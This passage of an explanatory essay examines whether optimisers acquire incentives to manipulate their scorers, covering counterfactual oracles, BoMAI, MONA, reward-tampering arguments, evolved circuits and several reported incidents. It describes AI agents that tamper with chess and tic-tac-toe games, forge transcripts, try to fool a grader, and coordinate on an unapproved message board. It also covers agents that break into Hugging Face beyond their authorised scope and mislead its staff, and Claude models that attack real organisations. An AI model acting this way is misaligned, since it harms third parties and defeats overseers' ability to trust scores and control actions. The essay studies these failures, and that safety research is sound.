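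Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea with 26 fictional companies. If the public saw the oracle's prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would earn 100 if nobody saw the prediction, an oracle that aimed to be right after publication would have to predict 175, because 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175. A perfect counterfactual oracle would predict 100, and the company would earn 130 if the public saw that prediction.

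So the drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. Heitzig objects that this premise is plainly false once we have read the answer. This is a serious problem for an investor, but a much smaller one for someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An engineer, for example, needs to know that a dam will fail if nobody hears about the danger.

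Learning only from erased answers also requires many more questions. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 that they can learn from, and users get no answer to those 1,000. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by erasing answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning. The answers are then only as good as that model's predictions about a situation that never occurs, in which the answer is erased.

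Heitzig would rather let the oracle talk about the real world but remove its choice of what to report. It would report a set of values fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, this set is the range from the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would approach. For the company above, the sequence would start at 100, continue with 130 and 148, and approach 175, so the oracle would report a range of 100 to 175, which may be too wide to be much use to an investor.

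### A locked room

A different approach is to let the agent pursue rewards only until its actions can affect the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses actions only to earn rewards in the current episode. It might be able to talk the operator into doing something terrible outside, but this would earn it no reward because the episode would already be over.

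A diagram of this arrangement has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it is pursuing. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter warn that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on a learned model of the world, which may contain such a path even though the world doesn't. For example, the agent might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both ideas fit the data perfectly. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change it.

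Their remedy is to make the agent prefer models that need little memory to compute what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so the agent should come to prefer models in which the outside world doesn't change until the door opens.

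The theorem says that as β approaches 0, so does the chance that the agent keeps returning to models with a path through the outside world. It depends on three main assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those the agent considers. This makes the agent impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate model with a dangerous path needs more memory than the true model. The evidence is thin. Among agents that did well on a public set of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.
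- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The theorem also doesn't establish when the dangerous models drop out. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, gives only informal arguments about the period before that and acknowledges that the design isn't practical.

Even in a perfect room, the agent has an incentive to convince the operator that its answer is correct, whether or not it is. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider this kind of deception fairly harmless, because the operators can discover a faulty solution and try again with a better understanding of the problem. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof but less so for a drug, since the operator might take a convincing but toxic formula out of the room and give it to patients.

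### Training for the next step only

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a more practical version of a short horizon in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a whole sequence of steps, so an agent can learn to use an early step to make a later one easy. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on its own reward and on an overseer's reward for how useful the step seems for the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

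The MONA paper uses the same terms as Everitt and colleagues to prove that, at a given step, an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and rewards.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. For a function that recognises prime numbers, all ten tests could use primes, and code that always answered "yes" would pass. Suppose that thorough and incomplete tests each earn 0.9, and that the code then earns 0.5 against thorough tests and 1.0 against incomplete ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the model earns 1.9 with incomplete tests and 1.4 with thorough ones, and has an incentive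 to write incomplete tests. MONA removes that incentive by counting only the 0.9 for the tests when it trains the model to write them. In the real experiment, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse code, according to separate tests that the model hadn't written.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored better than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mentions of it. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. In one case, the model described a Welsh teacher's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English teacher.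 The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

The trick came back when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval for the first step. Basing approval on real outcomes restored the incentive to influence later steps, which short-sighted training had removed. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy.

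Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge MONA's limits. A model can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that lists the expected answers. It can also gain by misleading the overseer. And it will probably miss brilliant strategies that nobody understands in advance, such as Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. For this reason they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought better monitoring was the first thing to try. Systems have become far more capable since then, so that advice probably deserves another look.

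### A predictor with nothing to gain

Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is a predictor trained on fixed data, so it is not rewarded for real-world outcomes. But when its answer would affect the outcome, it is still unclear what it should predict. In the 2025 version, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, users could ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, much as with the counterfactual oracle. The predictor would also carry no memory from one question to the next, so it could not easily pursue a plan across several answers.

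The 2025 paper points out a danger in questions that assume something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, and for these questions both parts of the ratio are zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a hidden goal could influence which one the predictor gives. An assumption like "you are not connected to anything" could cause this problem if the training data flatly contradicts it.

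In 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposed a different approach, in which a predictor estimates what would follow each possible announcement and separate code selects the answer. The predictor might estimate that announcing 30% would lead to a 30% chance of a bank run, and announcing 95% to a 95% chance. The code then chooses by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer of two self-fulfilling forecasts. The choice still affects the bank, but people can see that the code made it and which rule it followed. Heitzig offers a rule for this step that needs no human judgement. The code also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

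The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

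These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious plot would require many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards the effects of those answers. This is plausible for elaborate plots, but it does not cover unintentional mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. If a company connects the predictor to a program that tries whatever action should earn the most money, the combined system's actions affect its score again.

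### Would a capable agent take over its own reward?

These precautions matter most if capable agents would otherwise tend to interfere with their scorers. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that they would. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever it does something its operators like, and has to work out what earns the reward. The operators' satisfaction may earn it, or what counts may be the sending of the reward itself. Every reward the agent has received fits both explanations equally well.

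An agent that plans well has a reason to test which explanation is right, because it could get much more reward if the second one is. Suppose it gives the second explanation a 10% chance, and would lose 1 point by interfering with the reward signal once as a test. If interfering works, the agent gains an extra 0.2 points on each of its 1,000 remaining steps, or 200 points in total. The expected gain from the test is then 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 19 points. With only ten steps left, it would be 0.1 × 2 − 1 = −0.8 points, so short episodes can remove the incentive to test.

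An agent that rewards itself can always use more energy and security to protect that arrangement. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

This strong conclusion needs strong assumptions, and Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* discusses two of them. The first is that the agent has a wide enough range of actions to be able to interfere, which fails if it can do only a few simple things. The second is that an advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including us, if winning is possible. Both assumptions look reasonable for a very capable system with internet access, but neither applies to a program that ranks molecules.

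A deeper objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, discusses whether they do. Like the maze agent that learned to seek red things, a network trained on a reward may end up with some other goal, or only with habits, and would then have no reason to run the test described above. This weakens the prediction considerably for systems that have learned only habits, but much less for a system that explicitly plans for high scores, or one whose training included successful tampering.

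Designers can also change what an agent plans for. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. Consider a chess agent that could rewrite its rules to give a point for every move. Under its current rules, that future has many moves but no wins, so the change is worthless. This protects only the reward function, and an agent could still feed it false information, for instance by covering a camera.

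### When the incentive exists

An incentive to change something outside the task requires all of the following:

- The system's choices can affect that thing, directly or through people who act on its output.
- That thing affects the score as the scorer actually computes it, while the score still influences what the system does or which system the developers keep.
- The expected gain is larger than the cost, including the risk of being stopped.

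Even then, nothing happens unless the search or the training finds the opportunity. Engineers can create such an opportunity without giving the system any new actions. Suppose the owners of the cancer program replace its simulated cells with a laboratory test in which dying cancer cells light up and a camera measures the glow. A molecule that glows by itself would now get a high reading without killing anything. The program still chooses only among chemicals and has no information about cameras, but its choices now affect one. The search will favour glowing molecules if it comes across them. A molecule in a dish can't do much else to the reading, so the program's influence ends at the camera. If the candidates were pieces of code and the scorer ran each one on an ordinary networked computer, the same kind of search could affect much more than a camera.

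## AI agents that left their task to raise a score

If the argument about incentives is right, an agent with a very hard task and broad access to a computer should sometimes try to manipulate the scorer instead of doing the task. Researchers have seen language models do this in board games since 2025. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents did something similar on a much larger scale and broke into a real company.

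### Chess and tic-tac-toe

Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published the best-known test in February 2025. It gave language models access to a computer and told them to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. The models could edit the file that held the current position. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, although nobody had suggested it. Only o1-preview won this way, in 6% of its trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to tamper with the game only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

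The first two are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they act. This gave them a chance to infer that they were going to lose, which fits the earlier point that an incentive has no effect until the system finds an opportunity to act on it.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar test in which models played tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, so the models could win only by tampering with the game. Most of the models that cheated edited the file that held the board, for example to remove the opponent's pieces or give themselves an extra turn. Some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, replaced the opponent with a weaker one. Under a prompt labelled "no_lose", models often quit the game, which avoided a loss.

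This behaviour also occurs outside games. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did this at a noticeable rate in most of the eight. Grok 4 did it most and the Claude models least. Training a model to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially, while letting it reason for longer raised it slightly.

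### A benchmark with impossible tasks

ExploitGym, the evaluation that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, is a benchmark by university researchers. It measures whether a model can turn a reported security flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026). An agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must prove that it has broken in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. The instructions allowed the agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

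OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and on an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment with no direct internet access. The agents could install software from a shared internal package store.

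Some security flaws can't be used to break in, and it isn't always easy to tell which. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible for this reason. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, across many attempts. This doesn't prove that those tasks are impossible, but they were effectively impossible for the agents.

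These 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board where the trouble started. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The theorem-prover that might seize extra machines likewise had most reason to gamble on the problems it was least likely to solve honestly.

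### From a request for help to an attack

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main source for this part. They read the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the working that a model writes before it acts. When they report that an agent "believed" something, they mean that it wrote and acted as if it did.

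On July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing else in the target program used the output of the faulty part. It had noticed traces of other agents in the package store and found that it could leave text there, so it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting too. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

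The agents soon found a way to cheat on every task by working out how the benchmark generated its flags. They could then produce the right flag without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts, the records of everything they had done, to see whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't included any such check.

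So the agents tried to fool a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, others worked on forging transcripts, and others tried to interfere with the grading. One agent coordinated much of this and sent out hundreds of assignments.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The next morning it found a way to read private files on one of the company's servers and told the others. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, and about 700 had joined by the end. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

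According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

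The agents had not found a general way past the imaginary check by July 13, the last day Wijk and colleagues examined. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why.

### Forged records

Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or just over 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", because a different command had run in its place. All the forgeries they found were small, obvious tests like this one, and none was used to pass a task. A good forgery would be harder to spot, so they may have missed some.

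Many more agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. At least 20% wrote about it, and looser ways of counting gave about 50%. Agents that had already seen the cheated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their records, and some tried to erase it. They managed to edit some logs, but not the ones the transcripts came from.

The agents aimed their forgeries at the automatic scorer. They didn't try to disguise their chains of thought, which openly described the cheating and which a person could read. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, although some did mislead Hugging Face, for instance by giving a malicious change to its code a harmless description. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

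### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym, and had gone to extreme lengths to find them for "a rather narrow testing goal". Its August technical report still says that the agents tried to find solutions online, but adds that they also tried to trick the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

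To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI systems label the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
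| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling systems had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

The agents' situation also supports the investigators' view. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. They could already produce the flags, but they thought they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. Most of the board's work before the attack was on that problem.

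OpenAI's account is better supported at the start of the episode. The first agent to ask the others for Hugging Face credentials wanted to open a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a very similar benchmark. During the attack, agents also downloaded private files from that benchmark. But records of earlier attempts could contain either a solution or clues about the scoring, so even this evidence is ambiguous. Some agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left.

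Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They didn't have time to check the labels in the table carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't run the internal model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report, although they write that they noted any important removals. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

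Even so, their account seems better for most of the 700 agents. If the agents had only been looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet might have been enough to prevent the attack. But agents trying to understand their scorer could look for clues almost anywhere.

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read show that many of the models thought of what they were doing as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few weeks earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have seen their actions as cheating.

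### An attack that could not raise the score

Under the causal definition of an incentive, the agents had no incentive to attack Hugging Face, because nothing on its servers affected their scores. They already had flags that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that Hugging Face could affect their scores. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had warned that their agent in a sealed room might make this kind of mistake. An engineer who drew an accurate causal diagram of OpenAI's scorer would have found no arrow from Hugging Face to the score, but would have been wrong to conclude that the agents had no reason to attack it.

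When OpenAI looked back through its training records, it found cases where agents had earned a reward by leaving their task. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the original, copied it exactly and got the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the internal model.

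Training therefore rewarded agents for looking for ways around restrictions whenever the intended method was blocked, and the agents did the same in an evaluation where it gained them nothing. As with the maze agent and its red doors, it is unclear whether they had learned to want high scores or had just learned some useful habits.

The agents' treatment of one another suggests that they weren't acting only for their own scores. Some set alarms to send the others information about the scorer after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running. This couldn't help the agents that set the alarms, and it might have interfered with their grading. One called it "altruistic". Others agreed to crash their own target programs as an experiment, which would almost certainly make them fail. In some cases this could still fit with pursuing their own scores, because an agent that considered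 itself poisoned thought it had little left to lose. The agent that invented the alarms did put its own score first. It removed a more ambitious version after estimating the risk that it would spoil its result at more than 10%, and perhaps more than 20%.

OpenAI says it had trained its models to work in teams, using an official tool for sending messages, and that this habit carried over to an unapproved channel. That explanation seems plausible. It also means that we can't fully predict what a thousand agents will do together from the incentive of one. Few of them would have found the way into Hugging Face alone, but once one of them had posted it, joining in took little effort.

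### Claude and the companies it took for props

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

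These evaluations also involved capturing a flag, this time inside a made-up company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Three models took part, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real:

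- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real one, and in at least one it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It realised each time that the system was real but didn't stop for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
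- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. Later it noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

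Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts it reports mostly support it. Claude got out through access that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers. Given what it had been told, Claude could also reasonably think at first that everything it found was a permitted target.

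The cases differ on whether the false belief or the score caused the harm. The internal model's case suggests that the belief mattered a great deal, since the attack ended when the belief did. Opus 4.7's case points to the score, because it learned the truth and carried on. The two causes are hardest to separate in the case of Mythos 5. Its false belief let it keep going, and it never went back to check that belief, even when real computers started installing the package. It had earlier tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account and register with the package site. It is hard to see why it would go to so much trouble except to get the flag.

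The models probably kept searching so hard because they were pursuing the flag, and the belief probably explains why they treated strangers' computers as a permitted place to search. The belief can't explain what OpenAI's agents did, because many of them wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. Their important mistake was about the scorer. As Anthropic itself warns, three incidents without a controlled comparison don't show much about which models are safer.

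### Does any of this apply to narrow optimisers?

People who think the incidents reveal little about narrow systems can point first to how the models were contained. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' guardrails for the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had also been warnings. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the incident, OpenAI tested the models with the instructions and software it gives customers, and found that their tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

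The objection is fair, and better containment would have protected Hugging Face. But containment mattered only because OpenAI's agents found an unknown security flaw and used it to get out. The cancer program would have gone on comparing molecules in the same badly secured sandbox.

Fortune's article also pointed out that the models hadn't chosen their own goal, because OpenAI had set them a hacking test. The test already required them to break into things, so breaking into a system outside the test was a fairly small departure. The models were also general-purpose systems that could read a research paper and guess how a scorer worked, which a program that has only handled transistor sizes can't do.

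The part of this objection about hacking is the weaker part, because agents don't seem to need a hacking task to behave this way. The first agent that OpenAI's report describes trying to get out through the package store, on May 8, had a spreadsheet to fill in. The task referred to files on the internet that the agent couldn't open, so it attacked the package store to try to reach them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found models exploiting loopholes in tasks that involved no code. Hacking skill does make this behaviour far more damaging.

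The part about general systems is stronger, but accepting it means accepting that a narrow criterion doesn't make a system narrow, as the two ways of playing chess showed. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the criterion was about as narrow as possible, because a flag was either right or wrong. The system was broad because of the models and what they could do.

One objection is that a protein or circuit optimiser could not have done any of this, and that is true of an optimiser that only searches a fixed set of designs. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, possible chains of 100. None of them is a command to a computer, so searching them harder for a higher score could not produce an attack on Hugging Face.

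The list of candidates protects us in that case, but a company can drop the list without changing the score. It can ask a language model that can run commands to find the protein that a certain program rates highest. The agent can then choose proteins, but it may also be able to edit the program or look for somebody else's results. OpenAI saw a minor case of this in training on May 12, when an agent couldn't reach a protein database file that its task depended on. It left a note in the package store for any other agent that might have a copy. The next day, another agent from the same experiment needed the same file and looked for it on Hugging Face with a stranger's login.

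## Effects through hardware: the machine it runs on and the machines it designs

A search that only optimises a score might affect the world through hardware in two ways. It might somehow make use of the physical behaviour of the computer it runs on, which draws current and leaks radio waves. Or it might design hardware that people then manufacture and rely on. The best evidence about the first route comes from two experiments in which a simple search used physics that its designers had ignored.

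### A circuit that relied on unconnected parts

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted to see what a search would build without the usual rules of circuit design. He presented the result in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He gave the search 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from.

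The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the incoming signal with a clock. Thompson provided none, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time such slow tones in any obvious way. The search worked like this:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of bits.
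2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the output voltage.
3. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.
4. The computer kept the best string, produced 49 new ones by mixing and altering the better strings, and started again.

Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 rounds took about two weeks. The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. By round 3,500 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about round 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone.

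Thompson's measuring device reacted slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that passed its input straight through earned a few points, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He adjusted the scoring formula so that they scored zero.

Thompson tested which cells the final circuit relied on by holding them at constant values. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

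Chip designers treat a cell as a switch that is either on or off, and they try to stop neighbouring cells from interfering with each other. Without these rules, people could not understand a large circuit. The search scored arrangements only by their voltages, so it kept any arrangement that raised the score, whether or not the cells behaved like switches.

The drawback was that the circuit depended on its surroundings. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output flickered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another hundred rounds of search repaired it.

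### A circuit that picked up the computer next to it

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reported an even odder result. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. His search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. He gave it no capacitor, the part engineers usually use to set an oscillator's rhythm.

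His first attempts rewarded only oscillation and failed, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, which left the search with nothing to improve. He therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Half of his 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The scorer sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough for that long to earn a good score.

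Layzell's formula gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz, to keep the 50 Hz hum of the British mains from counting as oscillation. It did not exclude signals from the computers. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### Why a simulated search would have missed both

Thompson and Layzell scored real circuits, so anything in the laboratory that changed the voltage could change which circuits survived. When a search scores circuits in simulation, laboratory conditions don't affect the score unless a programmer has included them in the model.

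Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmer must decide beforehand which influences to include. Their own simulation of an evolved oscillator failed to oscillate, although it included the stray capacitance they expected. But some earlier circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and once they knew this, they could add the oscilloscope to a simulation as a resistance, and the simulated circuit worked.

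They list three conditions for a search to create a new sensor. The device must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed role, and those parts must respond to many kinds of disturbance. An ordinary computer meets the first condition but is designed not to meet the other two, since its gates turn slightly disturbed voltages back into clean zeros and ones. The cancer program would therefore give a molecule the same score with or without a radio transmitter beside the computer. A disturbance strong enough to corrupt the computer's memory could change a score, but it would be very unlikely to keep favouring the same molecule.

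Both experiments also concern only how the surroundings influence a circuit, not how a circuit influences its surroundings. The evolved radio received signals, and the experiment did not reward sending them. Neither search selected circuits for their effects on the room, apart from the voltage that the scorer measured.

### The sealed chamber on the Moon

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue from a website about AI alignment, raises the possibility that an AI could affect the outside world through the hardware it runs on. In it, Alice suggests putting an oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that people can't foresee every strategy of a much more intelligent system, and that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber.

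Alice then offers to run the system inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware. She doubts that it could work out how anything under its control affects the radio waves, or that a tiny change in them could end the world. Bob doesn't answer this and moves on to the possibility that the system manipulates the people who read its answers.

The physical effect he mentions is real. In 2014, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used software to make a computer's display cable transmit data to a phone a few metres away. But they knew about the cable, and they had programmed the phone to receive the signal.

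The Moon system could come to do something similar in two ways. The first is that training could select for it, as Layzell's search selected for receiving. Different versions of the system would have to emit different radio waves, something outside would have to respond, and the response would have to change the score while training was still running. Distance makes this very hard. A signal that spreads out freely is about 10<sup>16</sup> times weaker at Earth's distance than at four metres, before counting the effect of the chamber's walls. More importantly, if nothing that happens on Earth affects the score, a version that happened to transmit would have no advantage over one that didn't.

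Alternatively, the system could plan a transmission without a history of successful ones. It would have to know that it runs on a physical computer, which of its calculations cause which currents through three layers of software, who might be listening, how they would decode the signal, and what they would then do. It would have no way to test any of this. It would also need a reason to try, either a score that depends on outside events or a goal left behind by training.

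A large language model's training text includes descriptions of radio leaks from computers, so Alice's plan to keep it ignorant would fail at the first step. But controlling the leak from a particular machine takes far more knowledge than the fact that computers leak.

Bob is right that nobody can list every physical channel in advance. Layzell, for example, excluded the mains hum but missed the computers. This is a good reason to keep outside events from affecting the score, which doesn't require a complete list. For a system that plans, though, radio waves seem a minor worry compared with its answers, which people are supposed to read and act on. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a shared package store rather than a physical channel.

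### A small change to a Google chip

A company may manufacture millions of copies of a chip, so its design can affect far more people than a stray radio signal could. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a system that designs code, including code that describes circuits. Language models propose changes, automatic evaluators test and score them, and the system uses the best programs in its prompts for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, explains that a program must be both correct and highly ranked to stay in the pool.

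Google asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power used by an arithmetic circuit in its TPU, the company's chip for running AI, without changing what the circuit computes. AlphaEvolve found some bits that the circuit didn't need. Suppose, for example, that a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers. The largest possible sum is 255 + 255 = 510, which fits in 9 bits. If the circuit reserves 12 bits for the sum, three of them are always zero, and removing them saves space without changing any answer.

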